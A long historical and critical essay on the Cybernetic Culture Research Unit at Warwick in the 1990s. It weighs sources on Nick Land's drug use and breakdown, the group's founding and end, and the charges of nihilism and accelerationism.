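# The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit: its legend, its historians and its critics

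## What the group and a visiting journalist wrote at the time

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) was a small group of theorists that formed at the University of Warwick, in the English Midlands, in October 1995. Two academics, Sadie Plant and Nick Land, were at its centre, and most of the others were graduate students. The group left the university in about 1998 and petered out in the early 2000s. Its members wrote about computers, markets, science fiction and dance music, usually all at once, and few people outside their own circle read them. They are much better known today, largely because Land went on to become a theorist of the anti-democratic right with admirers in Silicon Valley. People who write about the group now tend to make one or more of three claims: that drugs wrecked it and Land with it, that its thought was nihilist, and that it fathered the accelerationism that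 now opposes AI safety. (Accelerationism is the view that we should speed up the runaway development of capitalism and technology, or that nobody can stop it.)

Few sources from the 1990s are available to check these claims against. They are the group's own texts and one long article by Simon Reynolds, a British music journalist who visited the group in 1998. The deliberate evasiveness of the texts and the article's odd publication history explain many of the errors that people still repeat.

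### Members and dates

*Renegade Academia* (Reynolds, 1999) gives the fullest early account of how the group began. Plant had been teaching cultural studies at Birmingham and was close to giving up university work when Warwick offered her a research fellowship in 1995, with the promise of her own research centre. She brought several Birmingham students with her, including Mark Fisher and Suzanne Livingston. Steve Goodman, a DJ who later recorded as Kode9, and Anna Greenspan arrived during the first year. Land already lectured at Warwick in continental philosophy (roughly, the modern French and German tradition) and had published one book, on the French writer Georges Bataille. Kodwo Eshun, a music journalist, was an associate member.

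Ccru's *Resume*, the group's own list of its activities, includes two conferences at Warwick in 1996, Afro-Futures in February and Virtual Futures in May, and a pamphlet series, *Abstract Culture*, published in "swarms" of five essays. The members gave their talks as performances. Robin Mackay, a Warwick student who designed *Abstract Culture*, explained the method to the music scholar Christopher Haworth in *Towards a Transcendental Deduction of Jungle (Interview) (Part 1)*. For a piece called "Swarmachines", everyone wrote passages, which they taped together on the floor of Fisher's flat. The day before the conference, they recorded the voices and laid them over a track of jungle, a fast British dance music made from chopped-up drum breaks.

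Plant quit in March 1997, and Land became director for what the university intended to be the group's last year. In October 1997 the group held a conference called Virotechnics at a media centre in Wolverhampton, 35 miles from campus. When Reynolds visited the group, he found three women and four men in an office above a Body Shop in Leamington Spa, a few miles from the university. The core of the group moved to London around 1999, and the last event on its list took place in Toronto in October 2001.

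These dates are accurate to the year, but sometimes not to the month. Mackay dates "Swarmachines" to January 1996, while the group's list puts it in the autumn, and he thinks Plant arrived in 1996. He also warns against treating his dates as authoritative.

### "Cyberpositive"

The idea that people later called accelerationism is older than the group. Plant and Land set it out in "Cyberpositive", an essay they first presented in 1992 at Pharmakon, a symposium on drug culture. According to Aphelis' *"Cyberpositive" by Sadie Plant and Nick Land*, an archive page that reproduces the opening, it reached print in 1994 in *Unnatural*, an anthology that Matthew Fuller edited. (The art collective Orphan Drift used the same title for a book in 1995, with chunks of Plant and Land inside it, and the two are easy to mix up.)

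The title plays on the vocabulary of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In negative feedback, a system's output counteracts whatever disturbed it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm enough. In positive feedback, the output strengthens its own cause and the process runs away, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the hum becomes a shriek. Wiener prized negative feedback because it keeps things steady, and distrusted positive feedback. Plant and Land favoured the positive kind. They were most interested in the market, which they thought was a runaway process that breeds disorder and breaks down the structures meant to control it, above all those of the state.

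The essay opens with two definitions: "Catastrophe is the past coming apart. Anastrophe is the future coming together." It then gives a long list of the troubles of the day, from global warming and AIDS to software viruses and the breakdown of the family. Plant and Land held that these events, which most readers would call catastrophes, were anastrophe as well. They thought the same events look like collapse to people inside history and like assembly from the point of view of whatever is coming.

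An obvious objection is that positive feedback usually burns itself out; the shriek from a loudspeaker, for example, does not develop into anything. Land's answer, which the theorist Amy Ireland (2017) sets out in an essay on the group's ideas about time, was to distinguish three kinds of circuit where Wiener had two. Some stabilise, some run away briefly and fail, and some run away for a long time because they keep redesigning themselves. The long-running circuits eventually change in kind, while the brief ones only produce more of the same. According to Ireland, the long-running process is driven by the loop in which money is used to buy commodities, which are then sold for more money. The distinction is real, but it does not settle whether capitalism is a long-running circuit, which is the point in dispute.

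Plant gave Reynolds a more down-to-earth account of the motive. She said left-wing critique could go on happily for ever and "wasn't ever going to get anywhere". She and Land had found passages in *A Thousand Plateaus*, by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, which she took as advice to let things go as fast as possible rather than slow them down. She connected this with Marx's picture of capitalism sweeping away the past: "Maybe it should sweep away faster". She also took from the historian Fernand Braudel the idea that the word "capitalism" covers both free markets and their opposite, state and corporate control. On that reading, siding with positive feedback means supporting street markets against corporations.

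Reynolds was not quite persuaded. He noticed that the bazaar described in the interviews was much more cheerful than the essay, in which "everything cyberpositive is an enemy of mankind". Plant was explaining in 1998 what she had meant in 1992, and she and Land had drifted apart in between. Her explanation is therefore better evidence of her own views than of Land's.

### Professor Barker

Theory-fiction mixes philosophical argument with invented characters, events and sources. The group meant the mixture seriously. Land told Reynolds that they ranked the novelist William Burroughs as highly as any theorist, and that "Marx is obviously a science fiction writer."

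The CCRU's best-known invention is Professor Barker, modelled on Arthur Conan Doyle's fictional explorer Professor Challenger, whom Deleuze and Guattari had borrowed for a chapter of *A Thousand Plateaus*. Barker's "Geo-Cosmic Theory of Trauma" treats human culture as one more layer of the Earth, with the same patterns recurring in metals, oceans, business cycles and drum rhythms. When Reynolds took Barker to be imaginary, Land objected, "we'd be a bit reluctant to say 'imaginary' now". He added that the group had learned far more from Barker than from supposedly real teachers.

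Barker is more than a joke, because the group's arguments rely partly on this made-up professor. Fisher, for example, wanted to get rid of the idea of alienation. He said the concept assumes that people had some authentic essence which capitalism then took away, whereas according to Barker everything is synthetic already. If Fisher had put forward that premise in his own name, he would have had to argue for it.

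The group coined the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself real because people believe it and act on it. Its favourite example at the end of the decade was the millennium bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. *A Short Prehistory of Ccru* (1999) argued that the bug would have done enormous damage "even if not one computer malfunctions", because governments and companies had already spent so much on preventing it. This is a sensible account of how panics work, and accepting it requires no belief in the occult.

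The group applied the method to itself, which is a problem for historians. The same text includes an announcement that the CCRU had sold concepts to a games company, Abstract Machines. A list of links under a 2005 repost of Reynolds's article includes a page for Abstract Machines on the CCRU's own website. The company and the game may have existed, but it seems more likely that the buyer and the seller were the same people.

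Ccru's *Communique One* (1998), which Reynolds received in answer to his questions, is even harder to use. In it the group claims to have "no genealogy, geographical centre, biographical attribution, or institutional dependency". Barker has become a unit of measurement, with human beings rated below one Barker and an entity called Unuttera rated at nine. But the same page lists real events with their dates, most of which agree with other sources. The group refused to say who did what, and why. An earlier email to Reynolds had mentioned Plant, as a "screen", and Land, as a "malfunctioning academic". *Communique One* names neither, and calls Warwick just "a UK University". A historian who took the group at its word would have to leave out Plant's part in founding it. By then that omission suited some of the members well enough, since Eshun thought they felt abandoned by her.

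### Reynolds and his article

Reynolds wrote "Renegade Academia" as a feature for *Lingua Franca*, an American magazine about university life, which never ran it. A shortened version appeared in *Springerin*, a Viennese art magazine, in 2000, according to his later note. In January 2005 Fisher reposted a short text on his own blog, k-punk, as Reynolds's *Simon's interview with CCRU (1998)*, with a note that gives the year as 1999. According to Aphelis, the essay was also included in *Sound Unbound*, a 2008 book. Reynolds put the long version on one of his blogs in 2009, and it is also on another, ReynoldsRetro (2014). The essay is usually dated 1999, but the reporting was done a little earlier. Reynolds describes a book by Eshun as forthcoming and expects an exhibition in October "of this year", and the group wrote in 1998 that it was planning the exhibition for that autumn.

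In Leamington he interviewed Land, Fisher, Goodman and Greenspan. He met Plant separately, in a Birmingham café, and also spoke to Eshun, Fuller and Maggie Roberts of Orphan Drift. His sources outside the circle included Judith Williamson, a hostile professor of cultural history, two unnamed former colleagues of Land and Plant, and, most usefully, Andrew Benjamin, the Philosophy Department's director of graduate studies. He was fairly careful about who had told him what. He introduced two stories about Land as "possibly apocryphal": that Land had once talked only in numbers, and that three entities had taken him over.

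Still, Reynolds was not a neutral visitor, because he had helped to form the scene he was reporting on. Mackay had named his own Warwick zine, *\*\*\*collapse*, after a chapter title in Reynolds's first book. Reynolds also wrote as an authority on rave, which takes up a large part of the article. Haworth (2023), in *Post-punk, Industrial Culture Zines, and the Information Dark Age*, argues that the group took its attitude to media "practically wholesale" from the occult-minded British zines of the 1980s, such as *Vague* and *Rapid Eye*, which Reynolds does not mention. A reader also commented under the blog post that students had run the first two Virtual Futures conferences and that Benjamin had nothing to do with them, whereas Reynolds had credited postgraduates attached to Benjamin's research centre.

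The cuts matter more than any of this because the short version, which was on the web years before the long one, leaves out Benjamin entirely. Anyone who relied on it got the students' account of their quarrel with Warwick and no reply from the university.

### "Does not, has not, and will never exist"

The earliest source for the most quoted sentence about the CCRU is the group's own email to Reynolds, which the short version dates to November 1997. In it, the group describes itself as the name of a door in the Philosophy Department, where "it is now officially said" that the Ccru "does not, has not, and will never exist". *Communique One*, from the following year, presents the words as something an institution "said of the Ccru", and the *Short Prehistory* of 1999 calls them "an official statement" from the group's former home. The group never named the official who made the statement or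 gave its date.

Benjamin, with some impatience, gave Reynolds a more mundane account. A plan for a research centre at Warwick had to go through various committees, including an external one that oversaw standards, and Plant resigned before the paperwork was finished. "Officially, you would then have to say that CCRU didn't ever exist," he said, but he added that informally it did exist and still did. It had an office about fifty metres from his own, with its name on the door, where students met for seminars. He thought the unit would have been a going concern if Plant had decided on an academic career.

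My guess, which fits the evidence fairly well, is that somebody in the department made a remark like Benjamin's, and the students enjoyed it and improved it. The words "will never" sound like the students' prose rather than a committee's.

Later writers have mostly made the line sound more official instead. Mackay called it the Philosophy Department's "dictum" in a talk that readthis.wtf published as *93–97 Rewind* (2021). In 2025 the art magazine Spike attributed it to "official Warwick records" in *Nick Land November*. An unsigned profile on BookWyrm, a site for readers, attributes it to members of the faculty. None of them cites a record. By the group's own definition, the sentence has become a fairly successful hyperstition. The blurb for *CCRU Recursed*, Penguin Random House's anthology of the group's writings, now uses it as a slogan.

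### Four things later writers get wrong

As Land's fame has grown, accounts of the unit have given him an earlier role in its history. Benjamin said that the unit was set up for Plant, and the students who came with her from Birmingham made up much of it. Mackay also says that Warwick hired her to found it. Land became director only after she left. But Monoskop's wiki entry, *Cybernetic Culture Research Unit*, credits them jointly, and the columnist Matthew d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, calls Plant Land's "co-founder". Spike names only Land as the founder and calls him Plant's "then-boyfriend". Reynolds had described them as former partners who were still close when she came to Warwick.

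Accounts of the unit's end usually describe an expulsion. Ireland describes the university "ejecting" it in 1997, but in a mock-scholarly passage about a lost occult book, which should not be relied on for institutional history. MSCP's *Invaders from the Future*, a course description from a Melbourne philosophy school, describes the group as "banished from academia", and the newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes it as "booted out". The publisher Urbanomic's note on the group says that the unit's frenzied activity disturbed the department, "resulting in the termination of the unit". This repeats a sentence in Reynolds's short version almost word for word, including the wrong name "Virotechnology" for the Virotechnics conference, but omits the opening words, "According to CCRU", which attributed the claim to the group itself.

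Benjamin's account, that the university wound down a unit it had never formally set up, is the better one. The hostility was real. One member of the department challenged Livingston's doctoral work by asking what neurology had to do with capitalism, and Plant said that it was hard to find external examiners for such students. But even Fisher, who was angrier than most, thought the department's strategy was "to wait for it to die rather than to actively kill it". *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Kritik Bakış's repost of a *New Yorker* article, says the unit lost its funding. The university did pay Plant's salary, but Mackay supposed that the only time anyone funded the group itself was for an exhibition in London in 1999.

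According to the same *New Yorker* article, Land lost his job. Reynolds reported that he resigned, and gave two reasons that do not quite match. The group told Reynolds that Land effectively had to resign in order to attend Virotechnics, because he had cancelled a seminar at which the department wanted him to explain where the research was going. Reynolds also explained that departments had to submit their publications for periodic assessment, and that Land felt obliged to leave at the end of the academic year because his work did not count as philosophy for this purpose. Benjamin is not quoted on the subject. Mackay, who had left by then, says only that Land "left or lost his job". A resignation under pressure fits all of these accounts, and nobody from the time describes a dismissal.

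The members came from the left and went on using Marx's terms, but in 1998 they were using them against the left. Plant, who had supported the miners in the strike of the mid-1980s, spoke well of the end of "the dependency culture" and compared the British left to the Church of England for deploring things and doing nothing about them. "Swarmachines" ends with the boast "alienated and loving it". Fisher, now known as a critic of neoliberalism, told Reynolds that "Marx has been outdated by cybernetic theory" and that it was a relief to have "the false memory-chip of Socialist authenticity" out of his head. Neither remark is in the short version that he put back online in 2005. Later accounts distort the members' politics more than anything else about the group. D'Ancona describes Land's old colleagues as "mostly creatures of the left and of post-Marxist theory", and a preface quoted on the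 blog Torpedo the Ark calls the CCRU a "quasi-department" of post-Marxist philosophy. "Post-Marxist" is fair if it means that they had taken up Marx's ideas and then moved beyond them.

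## What former students, colleagues and Land himself remember

The claim that drugs wrecked the group and Land depends mostly on what people remembered years later. In 1998 the members gave Reynolds guarded answers about drugs, and the only stimulant he described them serving was tea. Their allies in Orphan Drift spoke more openly, tracing their own collective to "experimentation with drugs and techno" and a meeting with Land in 1993. The other first-hand accounts appeared from about 2011, when Land already had a following and would soon have a bad reputation.

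### Cannabis and amphetamine

Two people remember cannabis in Land's office at Warwick. One is a former doctoral student, whose memoir, Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017), begins with the discovery that "your old PhD supervisor is satan". A knock on the door would set off a frantic clatter as Land hid his smoking equipment. The student was 24 when they met and Land was four years older, which dates this to about 1990, five years before the CCRU. The memoir is comic and fairly hostile, and it appeared when magazines wanted articles about the thinkers behind Donald Trump. But it does not mention amphetamine or a breakdown, and a writer who wanted to exaggerate Land's drug use would probably have claimed more than cannabis.

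The other is Iain Hamilton Grant, a philosopher from Land's circle, who spoke to Andy Beckett of the Guardian in the same month. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes him as saying that Land "had good drugs", meaning skunk, a strong kind of cannabis. Grant added that visits could be grim once Land started living in the office, with a tower of Pot Noodles and his underwear drying on the radiator. Grant was looking back about twenty years and had no obvious reason to damage or protect Land.

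There are also two witnesses for amphetamine, and they are closer to the matter. One is Mark Fisher, a member of the group who later became Land's political opponent. *Mark Fisher on Nick Land* (This Cage Is Worms, 2013) reproduces a passage in which Fisher wrote that speed, "in the abstract and the chemical sense", was crucial to Land's writing. In the same passage he called Land "our Nietzsche" and promised to raise serious problems with his ideas. Fisher was explaining why Land wrote short provocations instead of laborious academic argument. He did not say how much Land took, who else took it, or what harm it did.

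The second witness is Land. In "A Dirty Joke", the last piece in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of his writings from 1987 to 2007, he describes in the third person about a year of heavy amphetamine abuse that left him insane by any reasonable standard. He has also called the period amphetamine's "bear hug". His admission is weaker evidence than most because, unlike most people, he invented discreditable things about himself. He had claimed in writing to have come back from the dead. The amphetamine use is believable because Fisher mentions it too, but its duration and severity rest on Land's word alone.

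### Mackay's two accounts

The main source for the breakdown is Robin Mackay's 2012 essay "Nick Land: An Experiment in Inhumanism". Mackay arrived at Warwick as an undergraduate in about 1993 and took Land's course the following year. He later edited *Fanged Noumena* with the philosopher Ray Brassier, and *Sound and Concept* (Gamble and Mackay, 2015) introduces him as the director of Urbanomic, which published the book. As Land's editor and publisher, he had an interest in persuading people that Land was worth reading.

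He still acknowledged that in any normative, clinical or social sense, "very simply, Land did 'go mad,'" but he presented this as the outcome of a philosophical method. According to a passage in FoAM's *Nick Land*, Land was looking for a signal from outside human thought, and began by experimenting with writing. The search then "went beyond writing" and required "a total disregard of normative method". Afterwards Land documented the process carefully. His breakthrough had turned into a breakdown, and he took this as humiliating proof that human beings cannot escape the personal self.

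Mackay deserves credit for reporting that Land himself took the result as a defeat. But "experiment" is still a generous word, because Mackay describes no way for Land to tell whether a signal came from outside or from his own exhausted mind.

In an interview with Haworth some time after Fisher's death in 2017, Mackay remembered a period of "extreme number mania" shortly before Land left Warwick. At ten one morning, Land gave a seminar in a campus bar and handed out diagrams of a computer keyboard. He had marked the keys with the initials of the chapters of *A Thousand Plateaus* and drawn lines between them. Mackay admired this because Land had gone past any fear of embarrassment, but he also found it "pretty disturbing". When friends told Land they were worried about him, he answered that there was no need, since "the entity has something for me to do".

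Mackay was speaking at least twenty years later, but the diagrams survive in *Fanged Noumena*. He did not mention any drug in connection with these events. Land's interest in numbers predated them. A former colleague told Reynolds that in the early 1990s Land was working out the date of the next world market crash from earlier cycles, which "rather smacked of an infatuation with the power of numbers".

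### When it happened

The *New Yorker* article dates Land's breakdown to 1998 or earlier. In a 2025 interview for the Spectator, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, Sobchak says that Land "became burned out in the late 1990s", but names no witness. Beckett dates the breakdown to the early 2000s.

Mackay's evidence supports the earlier date, at least for the start of the trouble. Land's resignation took effect at the end of the 1997–98 academic year, so the seminar in the snow took place that winter at the latest. But when Reynolds met Land in 1998, he found him gentle, mischievous and able to explain the group's number diagrams at length. The group carried on for about three more years, and Mackay names Land, Fisher and Anna Greenspan as the source of most of its later mythology. Mackay also remembers things falling apart around the time of the London exhibition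 in 1999, "a very stressful, difficult time for everyone involved".

The different dates probably refer to different stages of a decline that lasted several years. The year of abuse Land describes would fit almost anywhere in that period.

Land wrote "Meltdown", his best-known essay, while he was a lecturer in good standing, at least two years before the number mania that Mackay describes. D'Ancona dates its most famous line to 1994, and Mackay put a recording of the essay, read by a computer voice, on a tape that came with the first issue of his zine, before Plant's students reached Warwick. Philosophy for Life mistakenly describes "Meltdown" as Land's last text from this period, scribbled "like Kurtz in the jungle" after he had lost his mind, and this mistake about dates has distorted how people read him.

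### How three entities became four demons

The story that demons possessed Land began with the way the whole group talked. Mackay told Haworth that they all made a habit of talking about "entities" acting through people, because it let them discuss how a piece of work had come about without crediting it to anyone. The people who had taken Current French Philosophy, the course on which Mackay first met Land, became an entity called Cur. Another entity was called Vauung. When Land told his friends about the entity that had a job for him, he was using the group's own language, which must have made it harder for them to judge how ill he was.

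He also told such stories to outsiders. *Okkultes Denken*, a German volume published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin, says that Land himself started most of the rumours about him, including one that various archaic powers lived inside him. The tale of the "three distinct entities", which Reynolds doubted, was going round by 1999.

In the autumn of 2025 the story reached a mass audience. Conrad Flynn, a podcaster with an interest in the occult, told Tucker Carlson's viewers that "the legend around Land" was that "at least three or four demons" had possessed him. This version turned the entities into demons and possibly added one. Flynn called it a legend, but he also said in his own voice that Land "will talk about being in communication with Satan". Muhammad (2025) responded to the episode on 6 October in *Nick Land, Accelerationism, and Techno-Occultism*.

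Sobchak asked Land about this later that month. Land replied that "when I use the term 'possession,' it's more philosophical", and that he didn't mean anything to do with horror films. He argued that nobody has a sealed inner self that produces all its own thoughts. Some thoughts come from outside, he said, and people may call their sources demons or spirits if they like. Most psychologists could accept a mild version of this, since everyone gets many of their thoughts from language and other people.

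When Sobchak suggested that the "lemurs", the spirits of the CCRU's mythology, must be allegorical, Land answered, "They're not metaphors," and said he was closer to Carlson's description of them as "time-traveling AIs from the future". So he rejects the exorcist's demons but keeps the idea that intelligent things outside us send us thoughts. He also showed little wish to stop the story. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* quotes him calling Flynn a "master of narrative".

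### The other members

Press accounts have extended Land's amphetamine use to the whole group. Spike mentions "a lot of amphetamines", d'Ancona lists "mostly dope and amphetamines" among the members' obsessions, and Sobchak writes that the group "was known for heavy use of amphetamines". None of them names anyone who saw it. In his Philosophy for Life, the writer Jules Evans said that several members "reportedly experienced breakdowns", without saying which members or who had reported it. In February 2025 he dropped the "reportedly" and wrote in his newsletter, Ecstatic Integration, that the whole group had "slid into amphetamine abuse, occult ceremonies, and madness".

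This may be partly true. Mackay speaks of the group's "intense period of productivity and insanity" after he left, and people who were unwell in their twenties have every right to keep quiet about it. But Mackay does not say that drugs broke the group up, and there were other reasons for it to end. It no longer had Plant or the support of a university, and the students were finishing their doctorates and taking teaching jobs. Writing about drugs, as Plant did in her 1999 book *Writing on Drugs*, is poor evidence of taking them, particularly for academics who had presented their first joint essay at a symposium on the subject.

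Telling the group's history as Land's biography encourages this confusion, because his collapse then looks like the whole group's. Some people who know the history well do put him at the centre. The blog scanshifts (2016) credits Plant and all the members with the emergence of accelerationism around Coventry, but still calls Land "the fundamental figure". Mackay partly agrees. He thinks that probably only Land's presence held the rival factions together while they planned the 1996 conference.

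The publications give a different impression. Land wrote one of the five texts in the first set of pamphlets, which CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024) reprints. The others were by Eshun, by Fisher and Mackay together, by Rohit Lekhi, and by the group as a whole. The reprint's introduction discusses retrospectives that stress Plant's role as founder and describe the group after she left as a "boys' club". These retrospectives credit Plant but overlook other women in the group. Mackay's list of the core members includes Greenspan, Suzanne Livingston and Luciana Parisi as well as Plant.

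### From the drugs to the ideas

Sobchak jokes that amphetamines "might explain why they developed a theory called 'accelerationism,'" but the idea is older than the group. Deleuze and Guattari recommended that people "accelerate the process" in 1972, and Plant and Land presented "Cyberpositive" in 1992, three years before the group existed. Expressiveegg, a hostile critic, writes in *Dark Enlightenment* that Land wrote *Fanged Noumena* in a "haze of amphetamine," but the book contains twenty years of work, and Land admits to about one year of abuse.

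Even if the drugs did produce the theory, it could still be true. We would have to look at economic history to find out whether capitalism is a runaway process that nobody can stop. The same critic also objects that Land's reading of Kant and Schopenhauer is facile, and that Land excuses himself from presenting a coherent case. Those objections are better because they would apply equally to a sober author.

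The drugs matter more when Land's own experience is the only evidence. He told Sobchak that much of his writing "feels like it came from the future", and that people do receive messages from beyond ordinary channels. Someone who has gone without sleep on amphetamine may well feel the same, without anything travelling back in time. Land's best reply is a story about a Canadian psychology professor, whom he does not name. He says the professor had his students invent a religion and perform its rituals, without drugs, and after a while they began to notice unexplained coincidences. Even if the story is accurate, students who are watching for coincidences will find some.

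Compact also asked Land about his influence on the technology industry. He said that if Flynn and Carlson thought he had had a "wacky, drug-fueled thought" which then passed into Silicon Valley, they had it backwards: "That stuff is coming back to us." He didn't deny the drugs, but claimed that the thought came from the future, so his condition when he received it was irrelevant. This argument works only for someone who already accepts that thoughts can come from the future.

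Land's prophecies can be checked. In "Meltdown" he lists dates leading to a "terrestrial meltdown singularity": 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before. If the halving continues forever, the gaps add up to 512 years, so the dates converge on 2012. Terence McKenna, an American advocate of psychedelic drugs whose ideas Reynolds lists among Land's interests, expected history to end that year, and Land may have worked backwards from McKenna's date. No singularity arrived in 2012, nor did the "really big upheaval" that Land had promised the Guardian for 1996.

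In the same essay, according to Compact, Land backed neural networks, which learn from examples, against the top-down programming that many researchers then preferred. He was right about that, but wrong that the world would end in 2012. The forecasts in "Meltdown" are therefore better judged one by one than dismissed because of Land's drug use or trusted because he was right about neural networks.

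## What critics find in the texts: the charge of nihilism

Critics who call the CCRU nihilist usually have Land's writing in mind. Land gave them the word in the title of his 1992 book, *The Thirst for Annihilation: Georges Bataille and Virulent Nihilism*. Reynolds described the book as a "remarkable if deranged" mixture of prose-poem, spiritual autobiography and rigorous commentary on Bataille. In *Land Down Under*, a report on Land's Australian admirers, Hurst (2026) quotes Land's advice in the book to "avoid the vulgarity of anthropomorphism", the habit of seeing everything in human terms.

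### What the word has meant

Nihilism can mean that nothing has any value, so that there is no reason to prefer one outcome to another. It can also mean only that human values have no special standing in the universe, a view better called anti-humanism, or that human extinction would be welcome. Critics tend to conflate these views, but anyone who welcomes extinction thinks one outcome better than another, and so cannot also believe that nothing has value. An anti-humanist may still want the human race to go on for ever.

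Land also used the word to describe what markets do. In *Meltdown*, he calls capital an "automatizing nihilist vortex" because it puts a price on everything and so replaces questions of worth with questions of money. Many Marxists would agree. But he lists "efficient neo-nihilism" among the names for a revolt against authority that he plainly supports.

Ray Brassier, Mackay's co-editor on *Fanged Noumena*, also accepts the word "nihilism". In *Ray Brassier interviewed by Marcin Rychter* he defines it as "a crisis of meaning" in which people have to explain what meaning is, having once taken it for granted. In a passage in 3:16 AM's *Nihil Unbound*, he adds that knowing that nothing matters still matters, because "it makes a difference to thinking". He cares too much about the truth to be a nihilist in the sense most people have in mind.

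In an essay from the winter of 1988–89, the young Land hoped that a violent feminist revolution would dissolve nationalism, racism and patriarchy, according to Mackay and Brassier's introduction to his *Fanged Noumena*. Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, quotes the essay's call for "a radical international socialism" and declines to read Land's later politics into his early work. But Wark finds that in Land's writing of the 1990s, capital has become the only agent, and "what it accelerates is extinction".

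### "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future"

This is the most famous sentence in "Meltdown", which Land presented at Warwick in May 1994 and the CCRU printed in 1997. Journalists usually take it as a forecast; d'Ancona opens his profile with it and treats it as a remark about the coming technological revolution.

A forecast needs a date and a way to tell whether it came true. Land supplied the date, since the sentence comes directly after his countdown to 2012. If "human" means the species, he was wrong. If he meant that people would survive but change beyond recognition, he did not say how much change would count. Progress in AI has given people better reasons to worry about the human future than they had in 2012, but a forecast made today would be a new one and would need its own evidence.

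The sentence may instead describe something already under way. Land argues in the same essay that employers treat technology as a substitute for wages, so machines take over one piece of work after another and people adapt to the machines. He concludes that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment". This requires that markets be indifferent to whether humans or machines do the work, which is plausible, and that no strong force push the other way, which is much harder to show. Spike Art Magazine suggests that Land's scenario has partly arrived as a "creeping erosion of human intellect" and a loss of protection for workers. That would support the claim that humans are losing ground, but not the stronger claim of "nothing human".

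If we read the sentence as an endorsement, it needs the further premise that whatever replaces us will be better or that we deserve to go, and no forecast can supply that. Lê (2018) illustrates this, without quite intending to, in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*. The mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge expected machines to surpass human intelligence, and Lê says they meant it as a warning. Land adopted their forecast but urged people to acquiesce.

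In "Meltdown" itself, Land never argues for the outcome, but he endorses it by taking sides in the story he tells. He denies that his tactics for reaching the future are "remotely a question of hope, aspiration or prophecy", and calls them communications engineering. He also argues that nobody can judge an infection without "a measure of insulation from it", but in the same sentence he offers a standard of his own, "viral efficiency". In his story, artificial intelligence is a slave in chains, the police try to contain it, and the reader has just shot three of them. Even the line that calls man "a problem, drag" describes how people look from capital's side.

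### Inevitability and blame

Judith Williamson, who used to quarrel with the group in public, made the moral objection at the time. She told Reynolds that "excitingly eroticised ideas about the flows of capital absolve one from morality", and that most of those flows do great harm. She called the group's attitude "inevitabilism" and thought it left out human agency. "Human will is not nothing", she said, and pointed to acts of courage and altruism in history.

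Reynolds contrasted this with a passage from *Zeros + Ones*, Plant's 1997 book about women and technology. Plant wrote that nothing takes "the credit--or the blame" for runaway tendencies, or for attempts to regulate them. Political struggles had played a part, she wrote, but cultures are too complex for anyone's efforts to explain how they change. Steve Goodman, speaking for the group, took the same view and called its analysis "materialist, rather than ideological". On this view, Williamson was wrong to look for agency in individual wills, because it had always belonged to whole systems of people, machines and markets.

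This is a reasonable answer about what drives history. Williamson's examples do not refute it, because a brave act can be admirable and still change very little. But she was also talking about morality, and the reply does not answer that part of her argument. Nobody can blame one trader among thousands for a market crash, but they can still blame a trader for lying to clients. People can also regret a process they cannot stop.

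In any case, the group did not consistently treat events as inevitable. Reynolds reports that its members believed in applying pressure at chosen points to speed up capitalism's tendencies towards chaos. If such pressure works, the direction in which people push matters, and they are responsible for it.

### Has capitalism dissolved the individual?

Alex Williams, who co-wrote a 2013 manifesto for a left-wing, anti-capitalist accelerationism, took Land's description more seriously than Williamson did, but thought it was false. In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) started from Deleuze and Guattari's caveat that capitalism breaks up settled ways of life but also rebuilds them. Thatcher and Reagan, for example, deregulated markets while preaching old-fashioned family values. Land left out the rebuilding, as Lê also acknowledges. Williams argued that capitalism had put technology to work "supporting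 the liberal individual subject" rather than erasing the person, and that people got "marginally improved consumer gadgetry".

The remark about gadgets now looks wrong, since nobody could describe AI that way today. On the point about individuals, though, Williams has so far described the technology better than Land. In March 2026, at the launch of Lê's book about Land, Hurst found that most conversations were about AI. Tutors talked about students who used ChatGPT for their essays and emails, lawyers about people who represented themselves in court and overwhelmed judges with paperwork, and single people about being accused of using ChatGPT to write their text messages. These are anecdotes, and a technology could easily begin by serving individuals and end by replacing them.

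Williams also accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. We may be moving fast, he wrote, but within capitalist limits that never change, whereas real acceleration would take us somewhere else. This objection depends on what one wants to speed up. Land wanted capital free from human interference, so he would hardly count staying within capitalism as a failure.

Williams also borrows a weaker argument from the philosopher Reza Negarestani. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, and in complex systems tiny errors grow into large ones. Williams infers that a process built on computation cannot match the continuous processes of nature, and so cannot become the runaway process Land imagined. But a machine does not have to copy nature exactly to outdo humans, who also round things off.

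Brassier also doubts that capital is as inhuman as Land believed. In an interview that Lê quotes, he says that global capitalism still depends on the "banal personal and psychological traits" of its traders, managers and shoppers. That is true but doesn't settle much, because an ant colony also depends on the traits of its ants and still does things that no ant intends. Land could accept the dependence and say that automation will end it, and the dispute would then be about how far automation can go.

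### Can the theory justify itself?

Brassier mainly questions whether the theory is entitled to make any claims at all. He set out this criticism in September 2010 at a symposium on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, in London. The other speakers included Fisher, Mackay and Williams, according to k-punk's *Accelerationism* (2010). Thus, several of Land's most serious critics had studied with him or published his work.

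The argument begins with Immanuel Kant, who held that we know things only as they appear to minds like ours, not as they are in themselves. Land kept this limit but held that what we cannot directly access is the material processes, capital above all, that produce our thoughts. Our ideas about the world are then by-products of these processes, a kind of illusion. But Land's idea of capital is one of those ideas, so it is unclear why anyone should believe it. According to Brassier, Land stopped asking whether a theory was true and asked whether it intensified the process it described. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021), a set of notes on the talk, quotes the question Brassier then asked: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?"

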